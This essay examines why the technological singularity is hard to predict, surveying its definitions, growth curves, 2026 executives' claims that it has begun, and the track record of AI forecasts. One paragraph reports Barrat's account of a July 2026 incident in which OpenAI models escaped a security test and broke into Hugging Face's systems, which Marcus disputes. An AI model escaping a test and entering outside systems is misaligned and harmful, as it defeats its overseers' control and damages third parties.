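# Why the technological singularity is hard to predict

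## What do people predict when they predict a singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than people make technical progress too fast for people to follow or foresee. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite value and stops being useful, as at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first person known to have applied it to technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching some singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gave the idea its present form, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor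 Ray Kurzweil, brought it to a mass readership.

Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and in 2026 the heads of several technology companies said that it had started. Whether they are right depends on which of three claims they mean by the word. Kurzweil claims that technological change accelerates, because technology improves by a steady percentage each year and so each absolute gain is larger than the last. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in intelligence. Vinge claimed that there is a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do.

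The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the various definitions of the singularity contradict one another more than they support one another. The clearest contradiction is between Kurzweil, who extends his trend curves past the singularity, and Vinge, who thought that curves drawn beforehand would be useless from that point on.

### Accelerating change and the shapes of growth

Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who doubted that a singularity would come. Engineers have to find a new way to fit more transistors on a chip for each doubling, so Moore's law is a record of how regularly they have done this, not a law of nature.

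Kurzweil extended the trend backwards. According to the archived encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, he described a single exponential curve running from electromechanical computers through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, with each new technology taking over from the last. He then extended the curve forwards to a time, some decades off, when all computers together would have more computing power than all human brains, and he expected superhuman AI at about the same time.

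The usefulness of extending a curve forward depends on its shape. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and about 1.05 million after forty. It becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises. In its simplest form the quantity is C / (T − t), where t is the date, T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite and C is a constant. If T is forty years away and the quantity starts at 1, it reaches 2 after twenty years, 4 after thirty, 8 after thirty-five and 16 after thirty-seven and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the forty years. Of the growth curves relevant here, only this one has a mathematical singularity.

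A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. If the quantity that doubles every two years has a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31 after ten years, compared with 32 on the exponential. After twenty years it reaches 506 instead of 1,024, and after forty years 999 instead of about a million. The two curves differ by only about 3 per cent at year ten, so they are hard to tell apart from past data alone.

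No date on an exponential curve is special. Kurzweil's year for the singularity, 2045, is when the curve reaches a level he chose. If the quantity doubles every two years, it would reach a level ten times higher less than seven years later, and nothing in the curve shows which level is the right one.

Accelerating change can be confirmed without anyone building a thinking machine. Confirming it requires long series of measurements, such as the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, in which the percentage gain holds steady or rises over decades. Vinge suspected that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and he thought that such progress without superhuman minds would merely produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

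### Explosion and horizon

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

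Good's argument for an intelligence explosion contains no growth rate. If each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the one before, the dates converge on a single date, as in the hyperbolic case. If every generation takes equally long and brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential. If the gains shrink fast enough, progress levels off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but people still dispute the premises this depends on.

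To confirm an intelligence explosion, observers would need to see a machine that outperforms the best people at every kind of intellectual work, including AI research, followed by a series of successors, each designed by the one before, with gains that do not shrink. A chart of chip speeds could not show this. Rapid progress by human engineers with very good tools would be a different event, though it might look much the same from outside.

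Vinge kept Good's mechanism and asked how it would affect human foresight. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds, he argued, would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. He called this the point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already encountered this problem. When they extrapolated carefully, they reached a point beyond which they could not see, and that point had once seemed millions of years away but now seemed close.

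The claim that a prediction horizon will arrive is about forecasters as much as machines, so it is hard to confirm. Forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons. To show that a horizon had arrived, one would have to find forecasters who used to succeed, show that they had begun to fail, and trace their failures to the work of superhuman minds.

Vinge did list some outward signs, which few others have done. As the singularity approached, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. The singularity itself would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible. He also described a world without a singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for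 each new generation of chips. People would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress.

### The dates

Besides Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave dates that others still cite, first in *Mind Children* (1988) and then in a revised forecast ten years later. The forecasts differ in which event they predict as well as in when they expect it.

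| Author and year | Date given | What would count as arrival | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century | A machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Before 2010, if the trend in computing held | Enough computing power for human-level AI | Depends on how much computing a brain does |
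| Vinge, 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Technology creates a greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2040, then 2050 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | AI exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity, and people merge with machines | Open |

Good's forecast is the easiest to judge. He named an event and a deadline, the deadline passed, and nobody had built the machine.

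Moravec's first forecast concerned hardware, and judging it requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, on which experts disagreed widely. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and a factor of ten billion is about thirty-three, so at one doubling every two years, the two minority estimates put parity at around 2012 and around 2058. The participants were looking at the same hardware trend, and their disagreement about the brain alone moved the date by more than forty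 years.

Vinge took more care over his date than most. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, a promise that never falls due. So Vinge named calendar years and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (He also wrote "within thirty years", which would make it 2023. The range is the more generous reading.)

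Vinge defines the event less precisely than its dates. It could come about through computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, through large networks that "wake up" together with their users, through links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, or through biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The third route is therefore broad enough that a lenient judge could have said the singularity had begun in 1993, twelve years before Vinge's range starts.

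Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has a similar weakness. In *Welcome to the singularity*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) describes the predicted event as AI overtaking humanity's collective intelligence while people transcend their biology by merging with computers. Other accounts mention only the merger. If machines outthink everybody in 2045 but hardly anyone has an implant, Kurzweil's supporters and critics could both claim to be right. His smaller dated predictions, about particular products and habits, are much easier to judge.

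For a long time, few people were interested in such dates. The book chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

### The claims that it has begun

By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were using what had been fringe language. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted in January 2025, "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, had announced the same thing in January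 and repeated it in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech in *Import AI 477* (2026) in which he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun.

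Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. In May 2026 he closed a Google event by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he used the word to mean "the era that we're in", which makes his claim impossible to disprove.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. That was fair when he wrote it in July, but Clark has since defined it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up.

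Predictions of a singularity are best supported when read as claims about accelerating change. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete at least half the time, based on how long a human expert would take. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that this length rose from about four minutes for a leading model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, a 180-fold rise in about two years, or a doubling roughly every three months. Clark points to progress in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them.

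Under Clark's definition, proofs that nobody has had time to read are evidence of a singularity. But no mathematician has kept up with all of mathematics for generations, so "hard to keep up" needs a threshold, and Clark gives none. Altman doesn't give one either. He wrote that progress is "one smooth curve", and *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* in The Indian Express reports that he said on a podcast that no single moment stood out as a tipping point. If so, there is no more reason to date the singularity to now than to 2015 or 2035.

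The Collisons did name a day, based on their own business figures. From January the number of companies founders incorporated through Stripe more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent on the year before. This growth in new firms is striking, but it is little evidence of whether any machine is more intelligent than a person. The Collisons themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

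The announcements fail as claims about an intelligence explosion, partly because the people who made them described something weaker. Altman called what OpenAI had in 2025 a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning that researchers used AI tools to build better AI, and he distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. Shivam reports that Russell pointed out that Altman did not expect AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research until March 2028. Clark says that AI is "contributing to its own development", which is true but much weaker than Good's claim.

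Marcus tested current systems against Good's definition. He took ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which a machine as good as the best people should be able to do, and judged that current systems could do at most two. Marcus made the count himself and is a party to the bet, but even a generous recount would fall far short of "all the intellectual activities of any man".

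The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about machine superintelligence for decades, was more sympathetic but stopped short of saying the singularity had arrived. In comments collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but found that AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. He compared working with today's AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day.

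James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, took Altman's side on different grounds. He cited an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Barrat took this to mean that AI had slipped out of human control. Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had launched the test, and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the break-in. Whoever is right, losing control of a machine is different from building an ultraintelligent one. A machine can escape its operators without being more intelligent than they are, and Good allowed for an ultraintelligent machine that stays docile.

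That leaves the prediction horizon. Altman wrote of an event horizon, but in the same essay he forecast systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots perhaps in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. Clark quoted Vinge on discarding our models, then told an audience of economists what to expect. Making forecasts doesn't prove that the horizon is still ahead, since people beyond it could keep making forecasts that turn out wrong. But judging by the results in mathematics, Altman's forecast for 2026 has held up rather well, which we shouldn't expect of a forecast written from beyond the horizon.

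La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years away and that nobody can predict with certainty what follows it. His view is the most consistent here because it places the point beyond which we can't predict in the future, which fits the description of the present as the foothills of the singularity.

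### Scoring an event without a definition

Bostrom offered a reason why the question might have no answer at the time. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses its event horizon without noticing, although there is no way back, and the singularity might be similar. But a physicist can calculate where the horizon lies from the black hole's mass, and nobody has a corresponding number for AI.

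The same forecast can get very different grades depending on how the judge defines the singularity, even when the facts are agreed. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose somebody said in 2020 that there was an 80 per cent chance of the singularity beginning by the end of 2026. A judge who takes the singularity to mean accelerating change, and accepts the METR figures, records a 1 and gives a score of 0.04. A judge who uses Good's definition records a 0 and gives a score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by saying 50 per cent. Altman's six words of January 2025 cannot be graded at all, because he allowed that we might be on either side of the singularity.

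Forecasters can avoid this if they settle on a test beforehand. Marcus and Brundage did so with their list of tasks. Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI, which he calls the Einstein test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it arrives by itself at Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. He has not suggested an equivalent for the singularity.

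## Did promised breakthroughs in artificial intelligence arrive on schedule?

Most of the well-known promises of breakthroughs in artificial intelligence came true decades late, if at all, but victory at the board game Go came early. Researchers and executives have made such promises since the 1950s. The promised breakthroughs are much narrower than a singularity, and many of the promises included both an event and a deadline, so readers can check them. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell (1958) made four of the most famous in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, has tallied the outcomes of executives' promises of driverless cars.

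| Promise | Promised date | What happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in important fields (Dostert, 1954) | 1957–1959 | Canada began translating weather bulletins by computer in 1977, and rough general translation reached the web in the late 1990s | About 20 years late for a narrow field, about 40 for general use |
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years late |
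| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, though people had posed it | At least 29 years late |
| A computer writes music that critics value (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Critics still disagree | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Has not happened | 59 years overdue |
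| A perceptron that reads and writes (US Navy, 1958) | About 1959 | Neural networks read bank cheques commercially from the mid-1990s | More than 35 years late |
| Machines can do any work a person can do (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Has not happened | 41 years overdue |
| Average human intelligence in a machine (attributed to Minsky, 1970, disputed) | 1973–1978 | Has not happened by most definitions | About 50 years overdue |
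| Computers that converse and translate (Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982) | 1992 | Fluent general chatbots arrived in 2022 | About 30 years late |
| A computer beats the best Go players (Coulom, 2014) | About 2024 | AlphaGo won in 2016 | 8 years early |
| Driverless cars (executives, 2017) | 18 of 20 forecasts due by the end of 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count | Up to 7 years overdue |

### Deadlines from 1954 to 2016

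In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, predicted in IBM's press release that machine translation in important fields might well be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three years hence". Twelve years later the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised US government agencies, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Most American funding for the work then ended. ALPAC's forecast was a better guide to the next decade than Dostert's, but it was also much less risky because it gave no date for success.

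Simon delivered his and Newell's forecasts in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. According to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he said there were already machines that "think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". He cited a handful of programs as evidence. One learned to tell two printed characters apart, one found proofs in mathematics, one played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", then said each of his four predictions would come true within ten years.

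The computer chess victory that Simon and Newell had predicted took forty years to arrive. At the pace of Moore's law, computing power would have grown about a million-fold in that time, and IBM's Deep Blue used the added power to examine some 200 million positions a second. They had expected programs to succeed by imitating the shortcuts of human thinkers, but Deep Blue relied largely on a different method. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read the articles about Simon and Newell's program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

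The other three predictions are harder to grade. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, but the prediction was that a computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it. A strict judge might not count that prediction as fulfilled until OpenAI published its mathematical papers in October 2026, and mathematicians have yet to check most of those. Nobody agreed beforehand which critics would have to like the music. Psychologists use computer models, but they still state most of their theories in words.

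The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy, which funded him, demonstrated it in July 1958 on an IBM computer, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The only promise with a date was that the Navy would have a perceptron that could read and write in about a year, for $100,000. By 1960, Rosenblatt's team had built a machine that could recognise simple shapes. The timetable proved too optimistic, but Brooks points out that the networks behind today's language models still have units of this kind at their core.

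The most quoted promise may not be genuine. In November 1970, Life magazine's Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Even without this quotation, there is evidence that the field's early optimism was misplaced, because Simon wrote in a 1965 book that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years.

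Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry gave its Fifth Generation project ten years from 1982 to build computers that would reason by logic and communicate with people in ordinary language. By 1992, roughly on schedule, the project had built parallel machines for logical inference that met its speed target. Few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become cheap and fast in the meantime. The machines' speed also did not give them the abilities the ministry had hoped for, and they could not hold a conversation.

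In Go, by contrast, the breakthrough came earlier than predicted. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Go allows far too many continuations for the kind of search that had won at chess, so Hut's pessimism was reasonable if methods stayed the same. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining.

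### Driverless cars in 2026

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that car and technology executives made in 2017 about when driverless cars would arrive. Eighteen of the dates had passed by the end of 2025, and he says none of the predictions has come true.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks argues that the meaning of "driverless" has changed. In 2017 people understood it to mean that a car would never need human help within a given area and in suitable weather. Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote staff, and the company pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open.

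A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much human help matters to Waymo's driverless cars. The cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo paused its service and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

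At the end of 2025 Waymo ran driverless taxis in five American cities and had promised to add five more in 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) wrote in July that he expected Waymo to keep that promise, although it had cut back on freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox runs a much smaller service. Tesla's service in Austin began with a company employee in the front passenger seat of every car, and reports in December 2025 that Tesla had removed these employees from some cars were confused. General Motors closed its driverless-car company, Cruise, in December 2024. Brooks is a sceptic who sells robots himself, and people in the industry would probably describe its progress more favourably, but even ten cities would be well short of what executives promised in 2017.

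### A cautious forecaster marks his own work

Brooks has also made dated forecasts, publishing three tables of them on 1 January 2018 that covered cars, robotics and AI, and human space flight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. For each event, he predicted that it would happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime. He reasons that research ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that forecasters go wrong when they assume a technology will spread as fast as the excitement about it.

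In January 2026 Rodney Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". Enthusiasts had called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent for most of the year. He had expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business last flew in 2024 and the other has paused its programme for two years. In AI, he had predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit those dates, although he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

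He also failed to anticipate how quickly SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches would increase. The rocket had launched 46 times when he wrote in 2018, and eight years later the total was 582, a growth rate of 38 per cent a year. He had made no forecast about Falcon 9, so this miss doesn't affect his score.

In July 2026 Brooks closed seven more forecasts, some 18 months before they were due, which left nineteen open and none dated before 2030. In one of the seven, he ruled that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028. That ruling looks safe, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. Even if it doubled its cities every year, it would not pass fifty until 2029.

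His good score is partly due to how he phrases his forecasts. Of the eighteen entries in his table on cars, only one gives a latest date. The others give an earliest date or say that he won't live to see the event, so they all stay correct if it never happens. His strictness about remote helpers also improves his score. He had written that a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he didn't count it because people could intervene. The executives' forecasts fail by this same standard, but without it his taxi forecast would have been far too late.

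### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Famous promises make a poor sample, so Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to find a better one. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI that researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-like mental abilities.

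Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median of a group of experts. If a forecaster predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These are judgement calls. Someone who says "within a hundred years" and someone who says "in about a hundred years" may well mean nearly the same thing, but his method can put them fifty years apart.

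The 95 predictions varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions put AI after 2100. However, 34 predictions, or 36 per cent, placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called their figures weak evidence for this explanation.

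Forecasters can keep pushing back the date for AI in good faith. Suppose AI has a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year. The median wait is then twenty years. If ten years pass without it, the median wait is still twenty years, because the yearly odds haven't changed. A careful forecaster with this view would say "twenty years" in 1990, 2000 and 2010. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. The forecaster would still have to explain why decades of research and faster computers had not changed the odds.

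Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed in 2007 after remarks by the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lifetime, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala had 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They rejected the law because only 12 of these predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

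This test was narrow, since it counts a forty-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are sixty as evidence against the law, even though that person hopes to see it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes a broader test. If people fit their dates to their own lifespans, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. Neither test supports the idea that forecasters choose their dates out of fear of death.

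The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were no better than anybody else's, or at least no different, came from a misread spreadsheet. It had placed 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year band. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and laymen who cited experts. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

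Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everybody else, though the numbers in each group are small. AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and statements about something other than general AI. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

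Occupation is therefore correlated with the date people predict, but this doesn't show that people in any occupation predict more accurately. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may come before their career. The correction doesn't affect the wide scatter of predictions, which wasn't calculated from the faulty column. Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the experts because of research showing that expert judgement works best when experts repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI don't get that kind of practice.

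### A hundred forecasts scored together

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Because they published the whole list in advance, nobody could later leave out the failed forecasts. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight technical experts rate every forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

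Judges passed about 45 per cent of the technology forecasts they assessed from *The Year 2000*. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that they gave their best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

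Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. He attributes this to long, steady trends in computing. Falling costs let more people experiment and learn, and their work kept the trends going. The economist John Kay (1998) noticed a similar exception in *The future is not what it used to be*. Somebody who had projected past progress forwards from 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little in electronics.

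Computing was the easiest field to forecast, yet forecasts of AI were poor, probably because they concerned a different kind of progress. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which comes from a lot of steady work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Computers become cheaper and more widespread through grind. Most of the missed promises in AI needed ideas that nobody yet had, and a forecaster can't easily predict when someone will think of them. Consistent with this distinction, the Fifth Generation project met its target for speed but missed its target for conversation.

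Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, though it isn't obvious that they expected so many to come true. Muehlhauser argues that they did. They called 25 "less likely" innovations on a separate list even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of between 17 and 83 per cent. They should then have given anything on the main list a chance above 83 per cent.

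If the forecasters had given every forecast on the main list a 90 per cent probability, with 45 per cent correct, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent every time. In computing alone, where 80 per cent were correct, the same confidence would have scored 0.17. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we cannot know how many of the successes were obvious at the time. Several forecasts were also vague, and the judges disagreed most about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

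### Which forecasts people remember

People repeat Simon's chess forecast because it was bold, came from a future Nobel laureate and failed. They rarely mention an early 1970s survey of 63 researchers by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. AI Impacts gives the survey's median forecast for human-level AI as fifty years, or the early 2020s. The survey seems to have offered no answer between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough. Still, it is much longer than the forecast the Life article attributed to Minsky.

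All six statements from before 1980 in the MIRI collection predicted waits shorter than the collection's median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about once in 64 times. Early researchers may have been unusually optimistic, or perhaps only the optimists made public statements. Later data suggest that the second effect is real, since AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people did.

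Scoring only the forecasts that have already failed causes a subtler error. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed resembled the rest, and concluded that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objected that short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively, and that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2010. All three ten-year forecasts have then failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. These six have an average wait of just under 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine, even though people made the same predictions each time. If the failed forecasts instead resemble the whole group, as they did in Armstrong and Sotala's MIRI data, then older and newer forecasts probably differed in some way.

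A forecaster's reputation is an unreliable guide to whether a forecast deserves trust. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. The Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by every sign available at the time, because they were the leading experts and had a plan of work, while Dreyfus was an outsider. Yet their proposal proved very inaccurate, and much of Dreyfus's criticism proved right.

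Other famous forecasts were too pessimistic. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but he points out that mobile telephones surprised even some of their promoters and that people once underestimated computers. He cites the doubts of Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker DEC. Olsen's famous remark that nobody needs a computer at home is another disputed quotation, since he later said he had meant a computer that runs the house.

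Famous cases have less influence on the results when a study covers many predictions. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Fye (2013) found that technology forecasts were more accurate when they had nearer dates or used quantitative methods. Forecasters who got the date wrong were as likely to predict the event too late as too early.

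## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions?

Kurzweil has judged between 86 and 94 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly so, depending on how he counted them. Two groups of volunteers put the figure at 42 and 30 per cent, and his predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Both sets come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book is the best available test of a singularity forecaster because its chapters on those years made more than 200 specific claims in advance. Kurzweil is also the best-known such forecaster, and he based these claims on the same "law of accelerating returns" he later used to date human-level AI and the singularity.

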